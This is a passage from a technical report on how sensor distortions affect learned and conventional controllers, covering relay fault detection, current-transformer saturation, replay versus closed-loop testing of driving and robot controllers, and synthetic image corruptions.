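Changing the penalty for false trips had no effect because the training data contained no false trips. Each training example consists of a stretch of recording, an action and its reward. The researchers had added examples of tripping the wrong line during a fault, but none of tripping before an event or during a harmless one, so the penalty never appeared in a reward. A controller that learned by trial and error in a simulator would have tried some false trips and been penalized for them.

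One part of the training method lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the recordings, which indirectly discourages false trips, but evidently not enough. An engineer who read only the reward formula could easily think the controller had learned to be cautious. Counting how often each reward occurs in the training data would have exposed the problem before testing.

### Would a one-millisecond response survive in a real relay?

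The boosted trees' median delay of 1.31 ms mostly reflects how often they make a decision. If faults begin at random moments and a detector always trips at its next decision, a 2.5 ms interval between decisions gives a median delay of 1.25 ms and a 95th percentile of about 2.4 ms. The trees' delays are close to both figures. At the median delay, only about eight of the 128 samples in the window come from the fault.

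The reinforcement-learning controller is even faster, with a median delay for correct trips of 0.104 ms, or one sample, and a 95th percentile of 1.667 ms. Its phasors use the last 192 samples, so one new sample that is 1,000 A higher than expected changes the calculated current by only about 10 A. The change is larger in the raw samples, which the controller also receives. In a simulation without noise, the controller can react to a very small change, but a real sensor's noise could hide such a change or produce a similar one.

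An anti-aliasing filter need not add much delay. A second-order Butterworth filter, a common design, delays the mains-frequency signal by about 0.1 ms with a 2,000 Hz cutoff and about 0.6 ms with a 400 Hz cutoff. But the lower cutoff would also weaken the high frequencies and sharp jumps that some of the trees' features measure.

False trips are probably a bigger obstacle than filtering, because harmless switching also causes sudden jumps. The PROTECT-90 detectors were never exposed to such switching, and the researchers say the features need to be tested on it separately.

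Field recordings suggest that distinguishing faults from other transients could be hard. In *Fault Inception Detection in Real-World Disturbance Data for Power System Protection*, Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues (2026) applied a detector with hand-written rules, not a learned one, to recordings from the French 90 kV grid. In 300 recordings that they reviewed by hand, the detector found 96.6% of the faults but also reported a fault in 24% of the recordings without one, mostly because of switching and other transients. A simpler rule based on how fast the current changed found only 39.7% of the faults. The 300 recordings were not a purely random sample, so these rates may not hold for the whole collection.

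The detector's estimate of when the fault began had a median error of 4.2 ms. This shows that the start of a fault can be much less clear in a real recording than in simulation, but the error cannot be compared directly with the simulated response time of 1.31 ms.

The published delays for the PROTECT-90 detectors and the reinforcement-learning controller also exclude communication and the breaker. The detectors' delays leave out measurement filtering and computing time as well, while the controller's leave out coordination with other relays and are counted in samples rather than measured as computing time. In their work on PROTECT-90, Abukhousa and colleagues do report a computing time of 0.528 ms for a small network on an ordinary processor. If the reinforcement-learning controller took that long, about five new samples would arrive before it finished each decision.

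Abukhousa and colleagues also wait for the whole window to fill with fault data, so their total is 20.53 ms for a one-cycle window and 5.59 ms for a quarter-cycle one. The shorter window lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points on clean data. In a separate test of eight types of network on streaming data, *Latency-Aware Deep Learning Benchmark for Real-Time Cyber-Physical Attack and Fault Classification* (Abukhousa, Zonouz and Meliopoulos, 2026) found response times under 15 ms but end-to-end delays of 50 to 90 ms.

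A designer may not need a one-millisecond response. A two-cycle breaker takes 40 ms to open at 50 Hz, so detecting a fault in 1 ms instead of 6 ms shortens the total time by only about 11%. The detector could use those 5 ms to wait for two more agreeing outputs. In the earlier example of a current transformer with heavy remanence, it would still decide before the core saturated at about 10 ms.

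## What changes when the controller's actions affect its later inputs?

The grid experiments described so far were replay tests, but many controllers affect their own later inputs. A car that steers too far left has a different view of the road a moment later, and an insulin pump that gives too much insulin changes the glucose level it will measure next. A closed-loop test includes this feedback by letting the controller's actions change the simulated or real system.

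Two equations describe the loop:

$$x(t+1) = f\big(x(t),\,u(t)\big), \qquad u(t) = g\big(x(t)+e(t)\big)$$

Here $x(t)$ is the true state at step $t$, such as a car's distance from the centre of its lane, and $u(t)$ is the controller's action. The function $g$ is the controller, $e(t)$ is the measurement error and $f$ is the system's response. An error changes the action, the action changes the next state, and the controller then measures that state. Depending on $f$ and $g$, the resulting deviation can die out, oscillate or grow. A replay test takes $x(t+1)$ from a recording whatever the controller does, so it tests $g$ without $f$. The offline training of the reinforcement-learning relay in the last section had the same limitation.

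### One bias and three delays

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a controller moves a car sideways at every step by 80% of its measured distance from the lane centre. The car starts at the centre, and at step 0 its camera begins to read 10 cm too far to the right. If measurements arrive $n$ steps late, then once the biased readings reach the controller, the car's position in centimetres (positive to the right) follows

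$$x(t+1) = x(t) - 0.8\,\big[x(t-n)+10\big]$$

| Delay | Step 3 | Step 6 | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −9.9 | −10.0 | −10.0 | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| One step | −16.0 | −6.7 | −13.8 | −9.8 | −8.7 |
| Two steps | −8.0 | −25.6 | 11.5 | −42.0 | 35.5 |

Without a delay, the car settles 10 cm left of the centre, where the camera reads zero. The loop keeps the car's error from exceeding the camera's. With a delay of one step, the controller corrects for a position the car has already left, so the car overshoots, but the swings die out. With a delay of two steps, the same controller makes each swing larger than the last.

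The deviation from the resting point, $d(t) = x(t)+10$, obeys $d(t+1) = d(t) - 0.8\,d(t-n)$. Trying a solution of the form $z^t$ gives

$$z^{n+1} = z^n - 0.8$$

Each step multiplies the swings by the size of the largest solution, so they grow if that size is above 1. It is 0.2 without a delay, 0.89 with a one-step delay and 1.08 with a two-step delay. The bias only started the oscillation, and a gust of wind would have done the same. A controller that corrected only 50% of the measured distance would be stable even with a two-step delay, because the limit for stability at that delay is about 62%.

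Suppose a tester replays a recording of a car that stays in the centre of its lane, with the same 10 cm bias added. After the first two steps, all three versions output an 8 cm correction to the left at every step, so they score the same. The score is also misleading for the version without a delay, because twenty corrections of 8 cm add up to 1.6 m, but in the closed loop that car never moves more than 10 cm.

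### When an error leads to unfamiliar states

The lane controller applies one rule everywhere. A learned controller may be accurate only near the states in its training data, so a small error can take it to a state where its rule no longer works. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, demonstrates the problem on a simulated joint, a simple model of part of a wearable robot. Its angle in radians follows

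$$x_{k+1} = 1.05\,x_k + 0.15\,x_k^3 + u_k + w_k$$

where $w_k$ is random noise. During training, a conventional controller made the joint follow a small motion of 0.3 radians in each direction, and a network learned to compensate for the forces that this controller had left uncorrected. At 0.3 radians the cubic term adds only 0.004 radians per step, so the training data barely showed it. At 2 radians, it would add 1.2.

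The network's mean squared error on the training data was 0.0001. Lippi then fixed its weights and had it work alongside the conventional controller on a much larger motion. The joint's motion diverged in 64 of 100 runs. In the other 36, the mean squared tracking error was 0.12, compared with 0.20 for the conventional controller alone, so averaging only those runs would make the network look like an improvement. The larger motion, not a sensor fault, took the network outside its training data. A distorted measurement could also do this by causing a wrong action.

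When robots learn by imitating people, one error can easily lead to others. *RobustVLA* (2025) reports that a single deviation, such as one caused by a miscalibrated or late motor, could ruin the rest of a task. The human demonstrations seldom included a recovery from a mistake, so the robots had little chance to learn how to recover.

### A building with drifting sensors

Feedback can also make sensor errors nearly harmless. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated ventilation in 20 zones for 30 days. The controller used a fixed rule, not a learned one. Every 15 minutes, it increased ventilation by 80% in any zone where the last carbon dioxide reading was at least 1,000 parts per million (ppm). A reference controller applied the same rule to the true concentration. Both simulations had the same occupants, weather and random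 disturbances, so any difference in results came from the sensors.

Saad Saoud made the sensors drift at random, added noise and removed some readings. He tested the rule on the raw readings and on the median of the last three.

| Condition | Input | Decisions that differed from the reference | Loss of comfort, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal drift | Raw | 2.59% | 0.001 |
| Normal drift | Median of three | 6.31% | 0.107 |
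| Eight times normal drift | Raw | 7.00% | 0.076 |
| Eight times normal drift | Median of three | 8.63% | 0.183 |
| 20% of readings missing | Raw | 3.89% | 0.034 |
| 20% of readings missing | Median of three | 6.88% | 0.177 |

The physical results barely changed. With normal drift and raw readings, carbon dioxide was above 1,000 ppm 41.26% of the time, compared with 41.27% for the reference controller and 48.23% without extra ventilation. At eight times the normal drift, the difference from the reference was only 0.2 percentage points, and energy use was about 0.3% higher. Saad Saoud also combined drift with missing readings in 48 tests of controllers that relied on sensors. None reached any of the limits he had set in advance for a material difference: 10% of decisions, 2 percentage points of time above 1,000 ppm, or one point of comfort.

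Several features of the system explain this. The controller ventilated unnecessarily about as often as it failed to ventilate when it should have, so the two errors largely cancelled. The concentration also changes slowly. With the simulation's time constant of 45 minutes, it moves only 28% of the way to its new level in one 15-minute step, so a single wrong decision has little effect. Many wrong decisions came when the concentration was close to 1,000 ppm, where either action does about equally well.

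The median filter made decisions worse because it added about 30 minutes of memory. If the readings rise from 940 to 980 and then 1,020 ppm, a controller using the raw readings increases ventilation at once. The median is still 980, so a controller using the filtered readings waits another 15 minutes. Another version of the filter also rejected sudden jumps and used the number of occupants when readings were missing, but it disagreed with the reference just as often as the plain filter. Rejecting jumps without the median left the disagreement at 2.60%, so the median filter caused the extra disagreement.

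Saad Saoud simulated a low-hazard system and did not calibrate the simulation to a real building. Fifteen minutes at 1,050 ppm matters little in an office, but a car can leave the road in a few seconds. The simulated drift also had no preferred direction, and he warns that a constant bias could do more damage. A sensor that always read 200 ppm too low would delay the extra ventilation until the true level reached 1,200 ppm. Averages over 20 zones could also hide one badly ventilated room.

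### Driving tests on recordings and in a simulator

Autonomous-driving researchers call replay tests "offline" and closed-loop tests "online". *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (December 2019) presented what it described as the first experimental comparison of the two. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues extended that work to three public networks that turn camera images into steering commands.

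One study tested three networks in 90 simulated driving scenarios. A network passed a scenario offline if its average steering error was below 2.5°, and online if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. The offline and online results differed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of the scenarios for the three networks. In almost all of these cases, the network passed offline and failed online.

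| Network | Scenarios passed offline | Of those, failed online | Failed online, all 90 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 53 | 40 (75%) | 76 (84%) |
| Chauffeur | 75 | 57 (76%) | 72 (80%) |
| Komanda | 66 | 53 (80%) | 76 (84%) |

A network that passed a scenario offline was only 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to fail it online than to fail an average scenario online. Failing offline predicted the online result much better, since 74 of the 76 offline failures also occurred online. In the other two, the road was too short for the car to drift far enough to fail.

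In one scenario, the steering error was below 1° on every image, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 m from the lane centre. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors that accumulate. They set the 2.5° limit because they calculated that an error of that size would take a car at 30 km/h about a metre off course in 2.7 seconds. By the same calculation, an uncorrected error of 1° would take it 1.5 m off course in about ten seconds.

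A closed-loop simulation took up to 20 or 30 minutes per scenario, so Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, in which the faster offline test would be enough. No rule was more than 71% accurate at predicting when the two tests would agree. The exact disagreement rates may not apply to newer systems, because the tested networks were trained on real road video and failed most of the simulated drives.

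The gap persists in newer work, though. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a closed-loop benchmark with 28 kinds of safety-critical events, in which the best of 20 learned driving models succeeded in 62% of cases and a rule-based planner in 81%. Better offline scores did not reliably lead to better closed-loop results. In *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driving software openpilot, longer offline training produced the smallest offline position error among the related versions, but also added the most drives that scored zero because of a failure that was the car's fault.

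Closed-loop tests can also mislead when they include only part of the feedback. In *Lao Siji*'s scenes, the other cars follow recorded paths and do not react to the tested car. If the tested car stops correctly but sets off late, a recorded car can hit it from behind, although a real driver might have braked. The choice of score also matters. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) points out that if a robot cannot fit through a gap to its goal, a score based on reaching the goal counts a correct stop as a failure.

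Some closed-loop driving tests change the scene while keeping the task the same. *Beyond Infraction Scores* cites a benchmark of 200 routes that pairs ordinary routes with versions that differ in only one factor, and reports an average drop of 22.8% in success rate. *WZPlanner* (2026) repeats 76 scenarios, most of them road works, on a clear day, in fog at dusk and in a storm at night. In these tests, the model with the best driving score did not complete the most routes successfully. Fog and storms test how a car responds to poor visibility rather than to a faulty camera. Robot experiments provide more direct evidence about corrupted images.

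### Robots with corrupted cameras

Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, tested a real robot arm that used two cameras and took instructions in words. Its two tasks were to put a cube in a box and to put a cup on a coaster. With clean images, it succeeded in all 20 attempts at each task. When software added motion blur to the live images, it succeeded once with the cube and twice with the cup. In a dimmed room, with noise added to the images, it failed all 40 attempts.

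By the benchmark's formula, the blur smeared each point over about a quarter of the image's shorter side. The failure rates therefore apply to a badly degraded camera, not to the slight blur of ordinary movement.

Fang and colleagues had also run a replay test, in which they gave the arm's controller fixed images from human demonstrations and measured how far its planned joint angles were from the demonstrated ones. Rain, snow, haze, noise and image compression raised the error by at most 8% even at full severity. Motion blur raised it by 15% at a low severity. At full severity, motion blur raised it by 134% and simulated low light by 117%.

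This replay test identified blur as a serious problem, and the closed-loop test confirmed it. But the size of the replay error did not predict the failure rate. Under simulated low light at 90% severity, the arm still succeeded in at least 8 of 10 attempts. A replay test can therefore help choose which distortions to try in a closed loop, but measuring how often the task fails still requires the closed-loop test.

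The task matters as much as the distortion. Fang and colleagues also applied seven image distortions, one at a time in random order, to simulated tasks that all used the same type of learned controller. A walking figure's score fell by 6%, from 974 to 915, while a running cheetah's fell by 98%, from 749 to 13. Perhaps a fast runner has less time to recover from a wrong step, but they did not test this. Across eight tasks, the average score was 769 with clean images, 594 when one distortion lasted for the whole attempt, and 562 when the distortions kept changing.

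In other simulated robot tests, the results depended strongly on the controller and the severity of the distortion. In *PolicyTrim* (2026), a standard controller still succeeded in 79.6% of attempts with blurred images and 83.2% with parts of the image hidden at random. *StableVLA* (2026) reports that, at the third level of a blur that imitates frosted glass, one configuration succeeded in 84.4% of attempts and another in none on the same group of tasks. With random noise, the second configuration's success rate fell from 50.2% at the third level to 0.6% at the fourth, a drop that testing only up to the third level would have missed.

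*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six robot controllers in simulation and found that moving the camera did more harm than changing the lighting, which had little effect. The average success rate was 58.26% when the camera's viewpoint changed. A moved camera resembles a bias because it changes how positions in the image correspond to positions in the room. The controllers' ranking on clean tasks did not reliably predict their robustness.

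*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports a real-robot experiment in which performance from a camera position not covered in training again depended on the task. A controller trained on images from several other positions succeeded in only 5 of 30 attempts at a headphone-stand task that requires precise alignment. Controllers performed much better with a laptop lid, which is larger and has a hinge that constrains the movement.

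### Predicting or proving safety from images

Closed-loop trials can cover only some of the situations a controller will meet, so researchers have also tried to predict or prove its safety from images. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, predict whether a system will stay safe over the next several images. For a racing car, their method takes a short run of recent camera images and outputs the probability that the car will stay on the track. They tested it on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and small physical cars.

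Mao and colleagues' method learns from recorded images and outcomes, so it needs neither the equation $f$ nor a formula for how the camera turns a state into an image. They also calibrate the probabilities, so that about 95% of the moments with a predicted 95% chance of safety should turn out safe. This calibration normally requires the calibration data to resemble the data in service. When the images change, they therefore adapt the part that judges safety, and they report that it stays accurate with far fewer false positives than without adaptation.

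Even a prediction that is well calibrated overall can fail during a particular sensor fault. Suppose the method predicts a 95% chance of safety at 1,000 moments and the car leaves the track after 50 of them. The prediction is correct on average. But if the lens is dirty at 40 of the 1,000 moments and the car leaves the track after all 40, the prediction is badly wrong whenever the lens is dirty. A tester would have to check calibration separately for each fault.

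Formal verification aims for a guarantee instead of a probability. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) start from a range of possible states, such as a robot arm at an angle between 40° and 45°. They calculate the darkest and brightest value each pixel could have over that range, then the range of actions the network could take, and then the range of states that could follow. They repeat the calculation for later steps. If no range includes an unsafe state, the controller is safe for the steps calculated.

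The calculated ranges also include some states the system can never reach, and they widen with every step, so the method can fail to prove that a safe controller is safe. Estornell and colleagues tested it on three simple simulated systems, including a pendulum and a cart with a pole, with images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At that size, calculating the pixel ranges took 4 to 26 seconds per step.

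Their guarantee depends on knowing $f$ and on an exact rule that gives the image for every state. In the experiments, this rule moves and rotates the objects in a scene but omits blur, noise and late images. An engineer could add some of these distortions to the rule, and could handle a known delay by including earlier states in $x$. Otherwise, the proof covers only a camera without those faults. In the lane example, a proof that the controller is stable without a delay would not apply if its measurements arrived two steps late.

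## How closely must a simulated distortion match the real one?

A simulated distortion must match the real one in the properties that the controller's decision depends on. Matching the size of the error is not enough, because two distortions that shrink a measured current by almost the same amount can lead the same relay to opposite decisions. A conventional differential relay is a good example because its rule is simple enough to work out by hand.

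### One relay, two distortions

A differential relay compares the current entering a piece of equipment with the current leaving it. During an external fault, one elsewhere on the grid, the same current flows through both sensors, so the relay should not trip. Suppose this current is a sine wave with a peak of 1. The first sensor measures it perfectly and the second distorts it.

The relay calculates a phasor for each sensor. The differential current is the magnitude of the difference between the two phasors, and the restraint current is the mean of their magnitudes. The relay trips if the ratio of differential to restraint current exceeds the slope, a setting that is 50% here.

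A tester might imitate saturation by clipping the second sensor's signal at plus and minus half its peak. A more realistic imitation follows the true current for the first 90° of each half-cycle and then drops to zero until the next half-cycle, roughly as a sensor with a saturated core does.

The phasor of a waveform $f(\theta)$ has a part $b$ in step with the true current and a part $a$ a quarter-cycle ahead of it:

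$$b = \frac{1}{\pi}\int_0^{2\pi} f(\theta)\sin\theta\,d\theta, \qquad a = \frac{1}{\pi}\int_0^{2\pi} f(\theta)\cos\theta\,d\theta$$

The clipped wave reaches its limit at 30°, or π/6. It is symmetrical about its peak, so $a$ is zero and

$$b = \frac{4}{\pi}\left[\int_0^{\pi/6}\sin^2\theta\,d\theta + \frac{1}{2}\int_{\pi/6}^{\pi/2}\sin\theta\,d\theta\right] = 0.609$$

For the idealised saturation, only the first half of each half-cycle contributes:

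$$b = \frac{2}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi/2}\sin^2\theta\,d\theta = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad a = \frac{2}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi/2}\sin\theta\cos\theta\,d\theta = \frac{1}{\pi}$$

The magnitude is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2} = 0.593$, and the phasor leads the true current by $\arctan(a/b)$, or about 32°.

| | Clipping at half the peak | Idealised saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Measured magnitude | 0.609 | 0.593 |
| Phase lead | 0° | 32° |
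| Differential current | 0.391 | 0.593 |
| Restraint current | 0.805 | 0.796 |
| Ratio | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Relay with a 50% slope | Holds | Trips wrongly |

The clipped case is close to the limit, and a magnitude of 0.593 without a phase shift would give a ratio of 0.51. Most of the gap between the two cases therefore comes from the phase. With clipping, this relay trips only when the measured magnitude falls below 0.60, whereas with saturation it already trips when the core cuts off at 106°, where the measured magnitude is still 74% of the true one.

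Other summary numbers can rank the two distortions in the wrong order. The root-mean-square value of the saturated wave is 71% of the true one, compared with 63% for the clipped wave, so a tester who judged severity by that value would consider the saturated wave milder.

The two tests also disagree under another definition of restraint. *CT Saturation Detection and Compensation*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, uses a relay that divides the differential current by the magnitude of the vector difference between the two currents and trips when this ratio reaches 0.3. The ratio is 0.24 in the clipped case and 0.39 in the saturated case, so the relay again holds in the first and trips in the second. In the original example, a relay with a slope above 74% would hold in both cases.

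The designer of a learned detector would face the same choice of inputs. If the detector received only the magnitudes of the currents, both distortions would give it nearly the same numbers, and the crude test would be an adequate substitute. If it received phases or raw samples, the two tests could give different results.

### What the idealisation leaves out

Xu, Proctor and colleagues use the same idealisation in *CT Saturation Tolerance for 87L Applications* to analyse relays that protect power lines. In their calculations, the phase lead grows to as much as 88° as the core saturates earlier in the half-cycle. They conclude that saturation will rarely stop such a relay from tripping for a fault on its own line, but can make it trip for a fault outside that line.

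The idealisation assumes that the current has no direct-current offset and that the sensor's output repeats every half-cycle. Xu and colleagues note that in a real fault the magnitude and phase errors both keep changing. The output of a real core also does not drop instantly to exactly zero. A steady cut at 90° implies a badly undersized transformer, whose core can carry only half the flux that even a symmetrical current needs. Saturation this deep more often comes from the offset and eases as the offset decays. The example proves that the two tests can disagree, but it does not show how often they would.

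### Simulated cores against measured ones

Chowdhury and colleagues compared two better models with laboratory measurements of a small 150:5 current transformer carrying a strongly offset current of 1,420 A. The core saturated after 10.13 ms, while the models predicted 10.75 and 11.13 ms. The researchers judged both models reasonably accurate.

A timing error of 1 ms can still change whether a relay near its limit trips. At 50 Hz, the core in the worked example saturates 5 ms into each half-cycle. If a model delayed saturation by 0.6 ms, the ratio would fall from 0.74 to about 0.57, and the simulated relay would still trip. With a delay of 1 ms, the ratio would fall to 0.48, and the simulated relay would not trip, although the real one would. The laboratory current had a different shape, so its timing errors may not apply exactly to this example. Chowdhury and colleagues allow for some error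 in their tests by reducing the saturated current by a further 5%.

Kasztenny, Jones and Mazereeuw, in *CT Saturation in Industrial Applications*, tested a more extreme case, in which small transformers rated at 50 A carry fault currents hundreds of times larger and their output shrinks to short pulses. The model they checked predicted the height of the pulses to within about 10 to 15%, but made them slightly too low and too narrow. It therefore exaggerated the distortion, whereas the models in the 150:5 test understated it by saturating late, so a tester cannot assume that a physical model will overstate the distortion.

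There is also some evidence that a learned model can transfer from a simulated core to real ones. Yang and colleagues trained a network on data from one simulated transformer to mark the saturated stretches of a waveform, so that software could reconstruct the true current from the rest. By one measure, the average reconstruction error was 1.5% on that simulated transformer, 1.9% on a different simulated one and 2.9% on 60 laboratory waveforms from three real ones. The laboratory waveforms all came from one test rig, so they are a narrow sample of what transformers in service produce.

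### Timing, channels and memory

A simulated distortion should begin and end when the real one would. In the 150:5 test, the real core delivered an accurate current for the first 10 ms, but clipping the same current at half its peak would start to alter it after about 4 ms. Clipping is therefore too harsh at first, and a detector that decides within 10 ms could fail the clipping test but work with the real sensor. Once the core has saturated, clipping can be too mild, because it holds the signal at half the peak while the real output collapses towards zero.

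Sensor errors can also outlast the event. After a breaker interrupts the line current, a saturated current transformer core releases its stored energy as a decaying current into the relay. In a simulation in *Determine Current Transformer Suitability Using EMTP Models* (Folkers, 1999), this current took about three cycles to fall below 0.5 A. A controller that checks whether the breaker has opened could mistake it for line current. Clipping the simulated line current cannot reproduce this error, because that current is zero once the breaker opens and clipping leaves it at zero.

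How the distortion differs between channels matters just as much. If both sensors in the worked example saturated identically, their readings would cancel and the ratio would be zero, however severe the distortion. A tester who applied the same saturation to every channel would therefore see a perfect result. Chowdhury and colleagues instead simulate one saturated transformer beside an ideal one, which they call the most conservative assumption. They point out that even a small difference in wire length can make two transformers behave very differently once they saturate.

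That assumption is severe but plausible. Yang and colleagues fed a differential relay algorithm the true current from one side and the output of a real transformer from the other. The algorithm tripped wrongly in 23 of 60 simulated external faults (38%). The cases ranged from no saturation to severe saturation, so that figure does not estimate the error rate in ordinary service. In the clipping test on grid fault detectors described earlier, Oelhaf and colleagues clipped the current channels without selecting the sensor that each fault would saturate.

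Some distortions depend on earlier events. Chowdhury and colleagues cite measurements in which current transformers made since 1995 kept 85 to 87% of their magnetism after use, compared with 70 to 75% for older ones. Many breakers close again automatically after a fault, sometimes within seconds, so if the fault is still there, the core may still be magnetized when the fault current returns.

A test that starts every fault with an unmagnetized sensor never produces this sequence. The tester can simulate two faults in a row or set the starting magnetism directly. Yang and colleagues set it directly in their training data, with values from −80% to +80%.

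### Where to insert the distortion

The order of the stages in a measurement chain matters, so the same distortion can have different effects depending on where the tester adds it. For example, suppose a heavily saturated transformer produces an 800 A pulse lasting 0.5 ms, the relay's filter spreads it into 400 A for 1 ms, and the converter cannot record more than 200 A. The relay filters the pulse before the converter clips it, so it records 200 A for 1 ms. If the tester clips the pulse before filtering it, the result is 100 A for 1 ms.

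These figures are simplified, but Kasztenny and colleagues describe the same effect in real relays, where the filter moves part of the pulse into the range the converter can measure. They add that most of these filters contain amplifiers that also clip, so an accurate simulation needs limits at both stages.

The relay then samples the waveform, and the current it calculates depends on where the samples fall. Kasztenny and colleagues show that at 12 samples per cycle, three samples in each cycle land on the pulses in one alignment and only two in another. A tester who always starts the recording at the same sample would see only one of the two resulting currents.

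Adding the distortion at the end of the signal chain is simpler but misses how it changes over time. Folkers passed a simulated saturated current through a model of a digital relay, including its filter, sampling and phasor calculation. The relay's reading started at about half the true value and then recovered. An overcurrent function with a high threshold could start to trip, stop for one or two cycles and start again. A tester who halved the phasor would get a steady low reading and miss this interruption.

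Distorting a signal after it has been scaled can produce an input that the network could never receive in service. Yang and colleagues divide each window by its largest absolute sample, so every window their network receives has a peak of exactly 1. If a tester clipped the signal at 0.5 after this step, the peak would be 0.5, and a failure on that input would not be evidence of how the network handles real saturation. Oelhaf and colleagues avoid this problem by distorting the raw windows before scaling them.

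The safest rule is to add each distortion where it physically arises and let the later stages process it.

### Formulas, models, recordings and hardware

| Source of the distorted input | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A formula, such as noise or clipping | How the decision changes as one kind of error grows, over thousands of cases | Phase shifts, memory and differences between sensors, unless the formula includes them |
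| A physical model of the sensor | The effect of offset, wiring and remanence, with the true current known | Any effect that the model leaves out |
| A recorded waveform | Combinations that nobody thought to simulate | Events that nobody recorded, and anything that the recorder removed |
| Real hardware connected to a simulation | Errors in the actual filter, converter, software and timing | Errors in the simulation that drives it, and rare cases, because each run takes time |

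A physical model reproduces only the effects its designer includes. The transformer model that Folkers used leaves out remanence, so it cannot be used to test how a detector responds to a fault soon after another one. The model is also valid only up to a few kilohertz, which makes it unsuitable for testing a detector that relies on very high frequencies.

Recordings contain real distortions, but usually not the true current. If a relay's own record shows a saturated waveform, an engineer has to estimate the true current, so the correct decision may be uncertain. In a laboratory, Yang and colleagues could measure the true current separately with a precision resistor. A recording has also already passed through one measurement chain, so playing it into a second relay filters it twice and cannot restore what the first filter removed. A recording made at a substation would also have missed the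 solar plants' voltage spikes if they arose inside the plants.

Engineers who test the actual device don't have to guess how its electronics behave. Kasztenny and colleagues played simulated saturated currents into real relays and lowered the trip setting until each relay operated consistently and on time. The results matched their predictions well for currents up to 200 times the transformer's rating. They repeated each test several times because they could not control how the relay's samples lined up with the waveform.

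A test on real hardware can also affect the next one. Chowdhury and colleagues warn that a relay's internal current transformers can stay magnetised after a test, and demagnetising them can take minutes. The researchers therefore ran most of their tests on a model of the relay's internal transformer and used the real hardware for spot checks. The same approach suits learned controllers, since a tester can run thousands of cases in software and then check whether the most important ones give the same results on the device.

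### Synthetic and real bad weather

The same question arises on a larger scale for camera-based systems, because adding artificial fog to a photograph is much easier than waiting for real fog. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on, all trained on the same set of ordinary street photographs. It tested them on similar photographs with 15 kinds of synthetic corruption, and on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow.

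They then calculated the correlation between the models' scores on synthetic images and their scores on real ones. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

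Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall figure that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy, though not for every condition. The separate figures justify that caution. Scores on synthetic fog account for only about 12% of the variation in scores on real fog (0.349²), so they would have been little help in choosing a model for foggy roads.

A realistic appearance is evidently not the most important property of a simulated distortion. The synthetic snow looked different from real snow to a human observer but predicted the models' performance best. Synthetic frost, which lays a picture of ice over the image, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. Perhaps synthetic frost and real fog hide similar information, but the researchers did not establish the reason for this result.

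These correlations compare models with each other and do not predict how often any one model will fail. If every model scored exactly 20 points lower in real snow than in synthetic snow, the correlation would still be 1. Part of the overall correlation may reflect that some models are better in all conditions. The study covers weather and darkness, not camera faults such as a dirty lens or a late image, and none of the models controlled a vehicle.

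### The case for crude distortions

Crude distortions take little work to implement, and other researchers can repeat them exactly. Oelhaf and colleagues call their clipping "deliberately simple" and leave a flux-based transformer model to future work. Their clipping still showed how fragile their simple neural network was at locating faults. Waiting for an accurate sensor model would have delayed or prevented this finding.

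A simulated distortion often doesn't need to match the real one in every detail. Chowdhury and colleagues doubled both the assumed magnetic permeability and the length of a simulated core, and the output changed little as long as the core's saturation voltage was right. Kasztenny and colleagues found that many unknowns had little effect on their conclusions, partly because the relay's converter cuts off the tops of the pulses and its calculations average what remains, so the details discarded at these stages cannot affect the relay's decision.

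Running a crude test at several levels can also make up for some of its inaccuracy. In the worked example, clipping at 37% of the peak instead of 50% gives a ratio of 0.74, the same as the idealised saturation. A tester who tried several clipping levels would have seen the relay trip and could then have used a physical model to check whether a real transformer would cause the same error.

When a controller fails under a crude simulated distortion, testers need to check whether a real sensor could produce the input that caused the failure. A pass is harder to interpret, because the simulation may leave out errors that the real distortion causes. For example, a controller that passes at every plausible level of clipping can tolerate a loss of magnitude, but the tester does not know how it would respond to a phase error of 32°, because symmetrical clipping does not shift the phase of a steady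 sine wave.

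## Do filters, signal correction and monitors solve the problem?

Filters, signal correction and monitors solve part of the problem, but each can also cause new failures. In two earlier examples from conventional controllers, a median filter made a building's ventilation decisions worse, and a hold on the A330's angle-of-attack signal let a second spike through. Software that reconstructs a distorted signal, training on distorted data, and monitors that take over from the controller can also introduce failures.

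### Reconstructing a saturated current

A saturated current transformer usually still delivers an accurate current for part of each cycle. Yang and colleagues, in work first published in 2022, use those parts to reconstruct the rest:

1. The software takes the latest 10 to 60 ms of current and scales it.
2. A neural network marks each sample as saturated or unsaturated. In the training data, a sample counted as saturated if it was wrong by at least 5% of the true current's peak.
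3. The software drops the saturated samples and fits the usual formula for a fault current to the others, adjusting the size $A$ and phase $\theta$ of the sine wave and the size $B$ and time constant $T$ of the decaying offset:

$$i(t) = A\cos(\omega t+\theta) + B\,e^{-t/T}$$

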